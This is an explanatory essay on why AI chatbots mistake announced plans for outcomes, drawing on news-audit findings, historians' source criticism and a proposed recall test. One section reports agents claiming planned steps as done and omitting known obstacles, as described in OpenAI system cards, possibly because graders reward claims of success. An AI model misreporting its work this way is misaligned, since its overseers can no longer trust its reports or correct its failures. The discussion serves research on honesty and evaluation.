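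Littler won the final that evening. Anyone who checked the alert against the results the next day would have marked it correct, although the software had no evidence for the claim when it wrote the alert. A tester can catch such errors only by comparing each statement with what was known when the software made it.

### Denials of recent events

American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes the exchange.

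The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its training text contained no evidence about events in January 2026. It should have searched the web or said that its information was too old. Instead, it treated a lack of reports as proof that nothing had happened, which is the opposite of the error in the darts alert. The case doesn't show how a model handles a plan, because the United States had not announced the raid in advance.

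Wired described such answers as expected behaviour for systems with a training cutoff. CJR disagrees, because when its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches. Chatbots don't search for every question, since searching takes time and computing power, and companies don't disclose what triggers a search. A spokesperson for Perplexity, another chatbot that gave Wired a wrong answer, said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may have spent less effort on it.

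Repeating the question once provides only weak evidence for that diagnosis, because by 5 January there was far more coverage to find and OpenAI could have adjusted its software in the meantime. But the repeat shows that a chatbot with an old training cutoff can still give an up-to-date answer.

Some models have refused to accept the current date. Storyboard18 reported that when the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, it kept insisting that the year was 2024. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it gained access to current information.

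The problem persisted three months later, even with web search. In the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, jefftk (2026), who uses several models at work, quotes from the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro writes before it answers. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who led the US Department of War, but its reasoning included the suspicion that the news articles from 2026 were "alternate reality or satire".

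In another of the post's examples, a user asked Gemini for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, and Gemini assumed that the user wanted a "future forecast" framed as "current news". It noted that it had already searched for scheduled events, and it intended to state what had occurred and then list scheduled events where useful. A model that takes its task to be writing a forecast in the style of news could easily report a scheduled event as a completed one without misreading anything. Yet jefftk found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the confusion was much more common in its reasoning than in what users saw.

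Other users have described similar behaviour. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer reports that the model treated a nonfiction text about 2025 as fiction while editing it. The forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding agent that added broken reference links to a website, then gave reasons why 2026 had not arrived. The agent might have invented the links even with the correct date, since models also make up references to old events.

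These reports fit the earlier finding that a model can correctly state the year in its prompt while its verb tenses still follow its training text. They also show that deployed products can make such errors, and that several people encountered the same error in Gemini over a period of months. They can't show how often these errors happen, because people share screenshots of absurd answers and have no reason to share ordinary ones. The companies also change their products often, so an error reported in January may no longer be reproducible in March.

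### An audit by public broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large study of errors in chatbots' answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinions, and context.

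They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini raises the overall figure considerably, since 76 per cent of its answers had a significant problem, compared with an average of about 34 per cent for the other three assistants. For the BBC's own questions, the share fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent, though the team adapted its method between the rounds.

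None of the five criteria separates plans from outcomes. If an assistant wrote that a planned tariff was already in force, a journalist could mark the answer down for accuracy, and also for sourcing if the cited article described the tariff only as planned. In the published totals, that answer would look the same as one with a misspelled name and a broken link, provided the journalist considered the problems in both answers significant. Errors about plans probably account for a small part of the 20 per cent of answers that had accuracy problems, but the audit can't show how small.

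Excluding sourcing problems, the individual question with the fewest significant problems, at 9 per cent, was how many countries the 2026 World Cup would be played in. An announcement was enough to answer this question because it was about a plan. The journalists would have tested the difference between plans and outcomes only if they had asked, a year before the tournament, which team had won it.

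The question of how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake was among the hardest, with significant problems in 47 per cent of answers. The EBU thinks assistants struggle with stories whose facts change quickly. A death toll published on the first day is an outcome report, but a week later it can be as out of date as an old opening date. An assistant therefore needs to pay attention to the dates of outcome reports too.

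When the audit came out, the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis, according to an EBU press release (2025). A later round could also ask the journalists whether the answer presents something planned as done, or something done as still planned.

### False statements, lies and overconfident claims

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, whatever the speaker believed. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. An overconfident claim is one the speaker makes more firmly than the evidence allows, though it may well be true.

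Suppose a model has read the announcements of 100 company mergers but nothing about what followed, and says that each merger went through. If 90 did, all 100 statements are still overconfident, because the model had no better evidence for the 90 true ones than for the 10 false ones. A test that checks only whether the statements are true would score the model at 90 per cent and miss the overconfidence in the 90 true statements. The model could fairly have said that each merger probably went through.

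ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture was false, and it was overconfident because nothing in its training text could have justified such a definite answer. The Littler alert was also false and overconfident. Neither case gives reason to suspect a lie.

Whether a language model can lie is disputed, because lying requires beliefs and intentions. Researchers can still look for behaviour that would count as lying in a person. If a model correctly labels a company's action as planned in a neutral setting but reports it as an achievement when given a reason to impress, ignorance can't explain the false report. GPT-4o-mini may have behaved this way when told to greenwash.

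The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better reading or newer information would prevent many honest errors. An overconfident model needs training to match its wording to its evidence, since more information would only reduce how often it guesses. Neither remedy would stop a model from misreporting something it has already identified correctly.

### Saying who said it and when

A speaker who knows only about a plan can still make an informative and safe statement. For example, a user might ask in December whether the factory has opened, when the model has only the press release of 3 March.

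| Answer | If it opened on 1 June | If it never opened | Does the press release support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened on 1 June." | True | False | No |
| "It has not opened." | False | True | No |
| "The company said in March that it would open on 1 June." | True | True | Yes |
| "It may or may not have opened." | True | True | It adds nothing to this |

The third answer stays true because it describes the announcement, which did take place. It includes the company's name and the month, so the user can see who made the claim and that the information is nine months old. The fourth answer is just as safe but leaves out all the information the model has.

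An attribution is also a factual claim, however, and an assistant that adds "the company said" without checking may only replace a false claim about the factory with one about the company. The BBC complained about the Littler alert partly because it appeared to come from the BBC, which had reported only the semi-final. In research cited by the EBU, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. The high rate of sourcing problems in the audit suggests that assistants often misattribute information. In one answer, Gemini named Radio France as its source but linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The Radio France programme it had relied on was satire.

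Even a correct attribution can mislead by omission. If the model also has information that the factory opened in September, the third answer is still true, but the user will assume that the model has nothing more recent, or even that the plan fell through. People normally expect a speaker to give the most useful information they have. An honest answer therefore includes the latest outcome the model has information about, or makes clear that the model has none.

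Perplexity's answer about Maduro shows that including a date doesn't always prevent a misleading answer. It stated that he "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", which was correct, so CJR calls the answer technically accurate but objects that it dismissed the question and implied that somebody had misled the user. Even "technically accurate" seems generous, because the answer also denied, without giving a date, that any American invasion had led to Maduro's capture, and suggested that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The date limited only the claim about his presidency and did not make the rest of the answer less confident. A better answer would have said that Maduro was still president in late 2025 and that the model could not tell what had happened since.

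### The cost of hedging every answer

A model could avoid nearly all false statements about plans by adding "but this may have changed" to everything. In the audit, assistants tended to show too little caution. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the earlier BBC round. The EBU's companion guide for developers lists an over-confident tone as a separate error.

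Hedging every claim would make the hedges useless. Suppose a user asks about 100 factories, and the model has reports that 80 of them opened but only announcements for the other 20. If the model hedges only those 20, the user knows which ones to check. If it hedges all 100, the user has to check every one or ignore the hedges. A hedge can also make a settled fact seem doubtful. "Reports suggest that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021" would make a reader wonder whether the reports were reliable.

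A simple measure can show whether a model hedges in the right places:

hedging gap = share hedged when only an announcement exists − share hedged when an outcome report exists

A model that hedges on 18 of the 20 uncertain factories and 4 of the 80 documented ones has a gap of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A model that always hedges or never hedges has a gap of 0.

When the completion rate for a type of plan is known, including it in an answer is more useful than a general warning. A model can report that most signed mergers close, or that hardly any green hydrogen plants open on schedule. Both statements leave the outcome uncertain, but they would lead an investor to opposite decisions.

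### When a model reports on its own work

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser and then telling the user what they did. An agent usually starts with a plan, and its final report may include a planned step it never carried out.

In an invented example, the factory's manager asks an agent to update the guest list for the opening, check it for duplicates and email it to the caterer. The program that checks for duplicates doesn't work, so the agent skips that step. It could then write any of these reports:

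- "I updated the list, checked it for duplicates and sent it." This is false, because the agent presents a planned step as done.
- "I updated the list and sent it." This is true, but the manager will probably assume that the check went well.
- "I updated the list and sent it, but I couldn't check for duplicates because the program failed." This tells the manager what still needs doing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes two tests for misleading reports. The first counts misleading claims in the final message of coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions, checks, tool access and work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second test used a task that would normally require a web search, but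 the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

These ratios compare two models and don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest reports, and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage such reports. The coding test also combines several kinds of false claim, so it gives no separate figure for planned steps reported as done.

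OpenAI's results from November 2026 were worse in this respect. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

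A report that leaves out an obstacle can still be true in every sentence, unlike one that presents a plan as done. The effect on the user may be the same. In the example, the manager sends no one to look for duplicates after either of the first two reports. OpenAI argues that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise. Moon (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, that the company had reportedly cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour.

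### Why the cause may differ from misreading

Unlike a model that has only a press release, an agent reporting on its own work usually has a record of which commands it ran and which ones failed, so missing information explains far fewer of its errors.

The two situations also differ in what training rewards. In much of an agent's training, a program or another model grades the result, and a grader that can't check everything may give a higher score to a report of complete success. Nothing comparable rewards a model for misreading a press release. OpenAI considers deceptive reports of success a plausible sign of a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations.

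The results for the GPT-6.2 models fit this explanation better than they fit misreading. These models are newer and more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so they are unlikely to be worse at noticing a missing file, yet they mentioned such obstacles less often. The improvement from extra instructions in Codex also suggests that the models could report obstacles when told to. That evidence is weaker because instructions can also make a model read more carefully, as the step-by-step prompts did for some models in the unfinished-gazebo test.

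Misreading could still cause some false reports. During a long task, an agent writes sentences such as "Next, I will check for duplicates", and these stay in the text it works from. When it writes the final report, its plans are mixed with records of what it did, much as press releases are mixed with news reports in a pretraining corpus. The agent could then mistake the plan for a record of a completed check, which is the error this report is about. It might also report a successful check out of habit, since people's written accounts of finished work usually end with one.

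Researchers could separate these causes by giving the task record to a second copy of the same model, one that did not do the work and has no stake in how it looks, and asking it to label each step as planned, attempted or completed. If the second copy labels the duplicate check as completed, the model probably misreads such records. If it correctly labels the failed check as attempted, but the first copy told the manager that the list had no duplicates, the model could read the record and the fault lies in how it reports.

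## What historians' and archivists' methods offer to data curation and testing

An archive, like an agent's record of its own work, holds both plans and results. A historian studying a royal wedding may find a printed programme, a draft speech and a guest's diary, and must decide which of them show what happened. Many of the questions historians ask in source criticism also apply to training text.

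### Who wrote a document, and what they could know

The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos describe two methods for evaluating documents in their 1898 manual *Introduction to the Study of History*. Historians use external criticism to establish where a document came from and internal criticism to judge how far to believe its contents.

External criticism starts with the author, place and date. If all three are unknown, Langlois and Seignobos consider the document "good for nothing". Historians can often work out a missing date from the contents, because the author probably wrote after the latest event mentioned and before the next event that a writer who knew of it would have mentioned. Suppose an undated web page describes the factory's hiring fair of 20 May and calls the opening "upcoming". Its author probably wrote it between 20 May and 1 June. This method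 would help with web corpora, most of which store only the date when a program collected each page.

Historians also look for copying. If three chroniclers describe the same event but two of them copied the third, there is only one independent account. Langlois and Seignobos write that even a hundred copies "amount to no more than one observation". Signs of copying include the same details in the same order and shared mistakes. If ten news sites misspell the factory manager's name in the same way, they probably all reworded one press release.

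In internal criticism, historians look for reasons why an author might have lied or been mistaken. Authors may lie for practical advantage, out of vanity, or because an official form requires them to record that everything went normally. They may be mistaken because they stood in the wrong place, wrote years later, or never saw the event. Langlois and Seignobos single out detailed accounts of ceremonies, because a writer is tempted to work "from the programme", and note that many reporters describe meetings they did not attend. Their rule is to distrust any account that follows a set formula too closely.

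Their most useful distinction for this subject is between an idea and a fact. A single document can prove that somebody had an idea, since the idea is there on the page, but it can never prove that something happened, because its author may have lied or made a mistake. So the press release of 3 March proves that somebody had the idea of a June opening, while even the newspaper report of 2 June leaves some doubt about whether the factory opened. When only one author reports a fact, they advise historians to attribute it to that author, as in "Caesar says that", without asserting it themselves.

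That rule is too strict for everyday questions. A chatbot that answered "one newspaper says that the factory opened" would often create needless doubt. Langlois and Seignobos accept that people seldom make mistakes about facts that lasted a long time or that many people saw. This exception covers the fact that a factory has been running for a year, but not the detail that the mayor cut the ribbon at ten o'clock.

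Marc Bloch, a French historian who wrote *The Historian's Craft* during the Second World War, preferred records that were not written to serve as evidence. A clerk's note of a flour delivery, for example, was not meant to impress later readers, as a royal chronicle was. For the factory, a neighbour's complaint about noise from the night shift may be better evidence than the company's own account of the opening, because the neighbour had no reason to prove that the factory existed. A job advertisement is weaker evidence because companies recruit before a factory opens, so the advertisement may only announce a plan.

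### Genuine documents about events that never happened

Diplomatics, a related discipline, studies how people create documents, what form the documents take, how they are passed on, and how they relate to their creators and to the facts in them (Duranti, 1989, *Diplomatics*). It began as a response to medieval forgeries. In 1681 the French monk Jean Mabillon published rules, based on about 200 examples, for judging charters by features such as their ink, script, seals and wording.

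Duranti separates three questions that people easily confuse:

- **Legal authenticity.** Did a public authority guarantee the document?
- **Diplomatic authenticity.** Did the right person write and sign it, in the manner of that time and place?
- **Historical authenticity.** Did the events in it take place?

Whether a document is genuine is a separate question from whether its contents are true. When medieval landowners lost a charter in a fire, some forged a replacement with the same contents. The replacement is false by the standards of law and diplomatics, but its information is true. A modern birth certificate with the wrong date of birth, by contrast, is a genuine document that contains false information.

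The factory's press release may likewise be genuine, with the right letterhead and signature, even if the factory never opened. Digital signatures and similar tools can therefore show that the company issued the release, but not that the plan succeeded.

Duranti also describes how the nineteenth-century scholar Julius Ficker noticed charters whose dates did not fit the places where rulers had supposedly issued them. He concluded that a legal act and the writing of its document can happen at different times. A record of an event therefore needs both the date of the event and the date of writing, but many web pages have only one date.

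In a later article in the series, Duranti writes that a document's form reveals its function. Minutes, invitations and receipts look different because people use them for different things. Form is a helpful clue for receipts and invitations, but less so for news, where a preview of an opening and a report on it can have the same layout and author.

### Festival books printed before the festival

European courts of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries published festival books, which described royal weddings, processions and tournaments. Some went to the printer before the festival took place. In *Festival Books in Europe from Renaissance to Rococo*, Watanabe-O'Kelly (1988) drew on about 400 of these books and found that they often describe what the court wanted to happen.

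The clearest case of an account written before its event describes a mounted tournament at Versailles in 1685. Spectators could buy it on the day and read it while they waited, and Watanabe-O'Kelly calls it a programme rather than a report. Its author admitted that it was hard to describe an event he had not yet seen, but well-placed people had given him the details. He could give the costumes, teams and rules, but not the winner or any last-minute changes.

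Two accounts of the celebrations for Emperor Leopold I's wedding in 1667, one in Italian and one in German, both describe General Montecuccoli riding in the display. But he had fallen ill, and somebody else took his place. The historian Hilde Haider-Pregler concluded that both accounts went to press before the event. A reader who counted them as two witnesses would be more confident that the general was there, although neither author could have seen him.

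An early printing date doesn't explain every false account. A French description of the London festivities for Princess Elizabeth's wedding in 1613 includes a masque, a kind of court play, that never took place. According to the historian David Norbrook, there were political and religious reasons to pretend that it had. Checking when an author wrote would expose out-of-date plans like the Montecuccoli accounts, but not necessarily a deliberate invention, which the masque seems to be.

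The playwright Thomas Dekker's account of James I's entry into London on 15 March 1604 includes both what was planned and what happened. According to the University of Victoria's *Dekker attacks Jonson's pedantry*, one scene, written to welcome the king at the edge of the city, was not performed. Yet the title, as given by the Map of London, describes the speeches and songs as "deliuered in the seuerall pageants". Dekker explained in a note to the reader that many of the speeches were not spoken, to avoid tiring the king, and that he had printed them as they should have been delivered. A program that labelled the book by its title would wrongly record those speeches as delivered. It might also get the year wrong, since the title gives it as 1603 because the English new year then began on 25 March.

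Mishaps in an account can be a sign that the author wrote it after the event. One account mentions rain that stopped the tournaments at a wedding in 1674, and another mentions a wind that blew down the triumphal arches in Copenhagen in 1634. Langlois and Seignobos warn that vivid detail alone proves little, because a liar can invent it. The mishaps are more convincing because they spoil the impression of splendour that the court was paying for.

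The absence of mishaps from an account proves much less than their presence. Watanabe-O'Kelly explains in *Early Modern Festival Books* that the conventions of these books did not allow authors to mention bad weather, inedible food or a shortage of wine. The mentions of rain and wind above show that authors sometimes broke the rule about weather, but an account without mishaps could still come from somebody who was there.

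Lopsided detail is another clue, but it has more than one possible explanation. An account of a tournament at Piacenza in 1574 has 43 pages on the procession and 20 lines on the fighting. The author may have seen the costumes in advance. He may also have known little about fighting, and he admitted he had no interest in it. A company web page with ten paragraphs on a new factory's design and one sentence on its opening could have an equally innocent explanation.

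### A speech that nobody gave

On 18 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon, the speechwriter William Safire sent President Nixon's chief of staff a memo headed "In Event of Moon Disaster". It contained a speech for Nixon to give if Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin could not leave the lunar surface. In the speech, Nixon tells the public that the two men know there is no hope of recovery. Armstrong and Aldrin returned safely, and Nixon never gave the speech.

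The speech describes the disaster as if it had already happened. Its opening sentence uses the future tense, saying that the men "will stay on the moon to rest in peace", but presents this as settled. A program that labelled only the speech's sentences would therefore mark the stranding as certain. Nixon could have read out the same words if the landing had failed, so the text of the speech cannot show whether he gave it. The evidence is in the memo's heading and date, which are lost when a website copies only the speech.

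Duranti distinguishes a draft, which is preparatory, from an original, which is complete and able to have the effect its author wanted. Safire's text remained a draft because the occasion for it never came. It is also weaker evidence of expectation than a festival programme such as the one for Versailles, which shows that the court expected a tournament. Safire's memo shows only that the White House had prepared for a disaster. Newspapers prepare in the same way when they write obituaries of living people.

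In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a film in which an AI-generated Nixon appears to deliver the speech written for him in case the Apollo 11 astronauts were stranded on the moon. The team made it to teach people about fabricated video. A transcript without that explanation could still enter a training corpus as a presidential address.

### Six labels for a document

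These methods suggest six labels that a person or a program could attach to a document, or preferably to each passage about an event:

- **Date written.** When did the author write this, as far as anyone can tell?
- **Date of the event.** When did the event happen, or when was it due?
- **Position to know.** Could the author have known the outcome, and from what source?
- **Purpose.** Was the text meant to advertise, remind, persuade, record or prepare for an emergency?
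- **Status of the event.** Does the passage present the event as planned, conditional, under way, postponed, held, not held or unclear?
- **Link to a later report.** Which later document gives the outcome?

The table applies them to the four factory documents from the beginning, assuming that the factory opened on time.

| Label | Press release | Calendar entry | Preview article | Report of the opening |
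|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date written | 3 March | March, day unknown | 31 May | 2 June |
| Date of the event | 1 June | 1 June | 1 June | 1 June |
| Position to know | Knew the plan but not the outcome | Author unknown, but too early to know the outcome | Had heard of no delay | Could know the outcome, but may not have attended |
| Purpose | Publicity | Reminder | News | News |
| Status | Planned | Planned | Planned | Held |
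| Later report | 2 June | 2 June | 2 June | None found |

Someone who wrote a passage before an event could not have known the outcome, however confident the wording. A later date does not prove that the writer knew the outcome, because someone writing in December may still be relying on a March press release announcing the plan.

A press release announcing a factory should keep the label "planned" even after the factory opens, because the label describes the passage, not the latest news. The outcome should be recorded in a link to a later source. This preserves what people knew at the time of the announcement and lets researchers hide the outcome when testing forecasts. If no later source is found, the entry should include the date of the search, such as "none found by 1 December", so that nobody takes an unsuccessful search as proof that the plan failed.

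Safire's speech would have the status "conditional", the purpose "preparation for an emergency", and a link to reports of the astronauts' return. Dekker's book would need different labels for the scenes that actors performed and the one they did not.

Developers could use the labels to count how many announcements in a corpus have a matching outcome report, and then look for the missing reports. They could also add the labels to the training text, but this is less promising on its own because models in earlier experiments often learned a plausible claim despite the warning attached to it.

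### Event databases, Wikipedia and archives

Political scientists already record plans separately from actions when they use CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme for turning news reports into lists of who did what to whom. Its 20 main categories separate "express intent to cooperate" from "provide aid", and "threaten" from "fight". If a government promises food aid in March and delivers it in June, the promise and the delivery get different codes, so a researcher can count deliveries without including promises.

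CAMEO provides a version of the status label, but it does not link a promise to later reports of whether the government kept it. Each event is a separate record, so a promise that came to nothing looks the same as one that the government kept. Researchers would have to match promises to deliveries themselves to find out how many governments kept their word.

Wikipedia has rules for covering plans and for statements that may become outdated. Under its "not a crystal ball" policy, a scheduled event should have its own article only if it is notable and almost certain to take place. The style guide discourages words like "currently" and recommends giving a date, as in "As of March 2026, the company planned to open the factory in June", which stays true whether or not the factory opens. Editors can also attach a hidden reminder to a sentence that displays a "needs update" notice after a chosen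 date.

The reminder is the closest equivalent of the missing link, because it prompts someone to look for the outcome at the right time. It works only if one editor adds it and another responds, and it does not update old copies of the article on other websites. The crystal-ball rule also makes Wikipedia a poor place to measure completion rates, because editors leave out doubtful plans, which makes announced events look more reliable than they are.

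Archivists document their own decisions as well as the materials they collect. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) recommends that people who collect data for machine learning do the same. It describes how archivists at the Hoover archives in California start from a mission statement, turn it into a collection policy, and judge whether a group of documents is rare and of authentic provenance before they index the documents. The paper calls much data collection for machine learning "laissez-faire", meaning that developers take what is available with little selection.

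Jo and Gebru's case study is WebText, the corpus of 8 million documents that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Jo and Gebru worry mainly about whose language this leaves out, since American Reddit users were more often young, male and urban. The same rule could also favor announcements of plans over reports of what became of them. An exciting product launch probably attracts more votes than the news, a year later, that the company has quietly dropped the product. If so, WebText would contain the announcement and not the outcome, and people could learn why only from a record of how OpenAI chose the pages.

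Jo and Gebru's five themes (consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy) do not cover whether an event took place. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) extends the archival approach to the corpora behind large language models and treats these corpora as worth studying in their own right. Frances Corry traces the influence of archival ideas on the "datasheets" in which researchers describe their datasets, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026). But a datasheet describes a whole dataset, in which announcements and outcome reports are mixed together.

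Duranti (2004) argues that the principles of diplomatics can guide the design of digital record systems. Labels for a document's date and purpose would be easiest to add when the document is created. A company's press office knows when and why it wrote a release, while someone who finds a copy five years later has to guess. Event listings show a limit of this approach, because they have fields for an event's status but many owners may never update them.

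### A recall test with cancelled events

Labels are worth the effort only if models confuse plans with outcomes, and existing recall tests have not established whether they do. A direct test would ask about real events that organisers announced and then held, postponed or cancelled. Both the planned date and the final outcome should fall at least a year before the model's training cutoff, so that reports of the outcome have had time to reach the corpus.

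The researchers should draw the events from old calendars, programmes and press releases that people published before the outcome. If they searched today's news for cancellations, they would find only the famous ones. They should then match events in groups of similar kind, size, country and year. Recurring events make close matches because the name stays the same:

| Series | Held as planned | Postponed or cancelled |
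|---|---|---|
| New York City Marathon | 2011 | 2012, cancelled after Hurricane Sandy |
| Eurovision Song Contest | 2019 | 2020, cancelled |
| Ryder Cup (golf) | 1999 | 2001, postponed to 2002 |
| Men's European football championship | 2016 | 2020, postponed to 2021 |

A model asked about a recurring event may answer with details from another year, so about half of the test should consist of one-off events such as conferences, concerts and factory openings. The test should also include cancellations from many different years. Otherwise a model could do well by assuming that everything planned for the spring of 2020 was cancelled.

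#### Questions

The model would answer with web search switched off and the current date in the prompt. Each question would begin a new conversation, so that one answer could not influence the next. For the New York City Marathon of 2012, the questions would be:

- "Did the 2012 New York City Marathon take place? If so, on what date?"
- "Did the organisers cancel the 2012 New York City Marathon?"
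- "Who won the men's race at the 2012 New York City Marathon?"
- "For what date did the organisers originally schedule the 2012 New York City Marathon?"

The opening question avoids the word "planned", which could hint that the plan failed. The question about cancellation catches models that answer "yes" to everything. The question about the winner assumes that the event took place, as users' questions often do. The last question checks whether the model learned the plan. Every prompt would state that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

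#### Scoring

The main score would come from the neutral question:

| Model's answer | Event held | Event postponed | Event cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took place on the announced date | Correct | Plan taken for outcome | Plan taken for outcome |
| It took place on another date | Wrong date | Correct if the date is right | Invented outcome |
| It did not take place | False denial | False denial | Correct |
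| I don't know | No answer | No answer | No answer |

A single total would hide the opposite errors, so the researchers should report two rates, counting only events whose original date the model recalls:

plan-as-done rate = cancelled events placed on their announced date ÷ all cancelled events

false-denial rate = held events denied ÷ all held events

The researchers should report the share of "I don't know" answers alongside these rates, because a model could lower both rates by refusing to answer. They should report postponed events separately. They would also have to decide in advance how to treat partial cases, such as a conference that moved online.

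Some models may say that almost any plausible event took place. To measure this, the researchers would add events that nobody ever announced, such as a Ryder Cup in 2013, a year between two scheduled tournaments. Suppose a model says that 30 per cent of cancelled events took place, on any date, and that 5 per cent of never-announced events did. The difference, 25 percentage points, estimates the effect of the announcements better than the 30 per cent does. With 80 events in each group, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 11 points, which is small enough to detect a large effect. About 300 events per group would halve the margin.

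#### Fame and coverage

Famous events are easier to recall, and a cancellation can make an event famous. Researchers should therefore measure fame by news articles and Wikipedia page views from before the cancellation. Matching events on today's totals would pair a small festival that collapsed in scandal with a large one that went well.

Curators need to count reports of an event's outcome separately from announcements of it, because a model may answer wrongly only because its training data didn't include the cancellation. The most useful comparison is between cancelled events with the same number of cancellation reports but different numbers of announcements. If the model makes more mistakes about the heavily announced events, the announcements are misleading it. If its mistakes depend only on the number of cancellation reports, it lacks information.

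That count requires a searchable corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* notes that pretraining corpora are hard to analyse because of their size and lack of public release, so the full test would work best on a model with public training data, such as OLMo2. For a commercial model, the researchers could estimate coverage from news archives but would not know which articles the developer had used.

Finally, testers should give the same model an announcement and a cancellation report for each event, then ask the neutral question again. If the model answers correctly with the documents but answers from memory that the cancelled marathon took place, the problem lies in what it learned or recalled. If it fails even with both documents, better training text may not help much.

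### Objections to labelling

The most obvious objection is cost. At two minutes per document, labeling WebText's 8 million documents by hand would take about 270,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 people. WebText is small by current standards, at about 40 gigabytes. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, is 200 times that size. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that full-time staff and documentation are expensive at large scale, and suggest that institutions share the work.

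Such a corpus would be too large to label by hand, but researchers already use small models to label trillions of tokens by topic and format, and they could add labels for date, purpose and status. They could also leave much of the text unlabeled. *The Common Pile v0.1*, for example, draws on 30 known sources, and its computer code doesn't need labels for whether planned events happened. Linking plans to later reports would still take a lot of computation, because a program has to compare documents across the whole corpus. The automatic method described earlier for matching predictions to outcomes also made mistakes.

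Labelling errors are more serious than a program's accuracy might suggest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages describe plans and 900 report outcomes, and a program labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It finds 95 of the plans but also marks 45 outcome reports as plans, so nearly a third of the passages labelled "planned" describe things that happened. If a developer trained a model to doubt that the events in those passages occurred, the model would learn to deny some real events.

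The remedy is to make "unclear" an ordinary label. Langlois and Seignobos include "statement of unknown value" among their categories. They regard excessive distrust as almost as harmful as credulity, and give the example of Père Hardouin, a scholar who decided that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. Mistaken labels also do less damage when researchers use them to count documents than when developers use them to train a model, because a person can check a sample and correct the count.

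Adding missing outcome reports is a better use of the labels than deleting announcements. Historians keep the Versailles programme because it is excellent evidence of what the court intended, even though it cannot show who won. Deleting announcements would remove one source of confusion, but a model trained without them could not tell a user what the company had promised, or that the factory opened three months late. It would also have no information about events due after the cutoff. Some outcomes would be lost too, because many articles contain both kinds of information.

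Larger models may make some labels unnecessary. They can often tell from the wording and the date whether a passage describes a plan, and a program that assigns the status label uses the same clues. Labels are more likely to be needed when they add information that is not in the text. If the training data contained only Safire's speech, even a very capable model could not learn from it that Nixon never gave the speech. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) argues more generally that bigger models are not always better and that not all training data is equivalent, although it doesn't test models on plans and outcomes.

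Web search can supply a missing outcome, but it also returns old announcements, so the model still has to tell the two apart. The same difficulty arises in archives. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, by Finn and Khosrowi, describes chatbots that help people search historical collections. One archive invites users to ask for a summary of what happened on 1 January 1944, and the chatbot answers with references to its sources. If the only surviving source for a concert that evening is a notice from the day before, the chatbot cannot find a report that the concert took place. If the notice were labelled as an announcement from 31 December, the chatbot could at least answer that the organisers had planned a concert.
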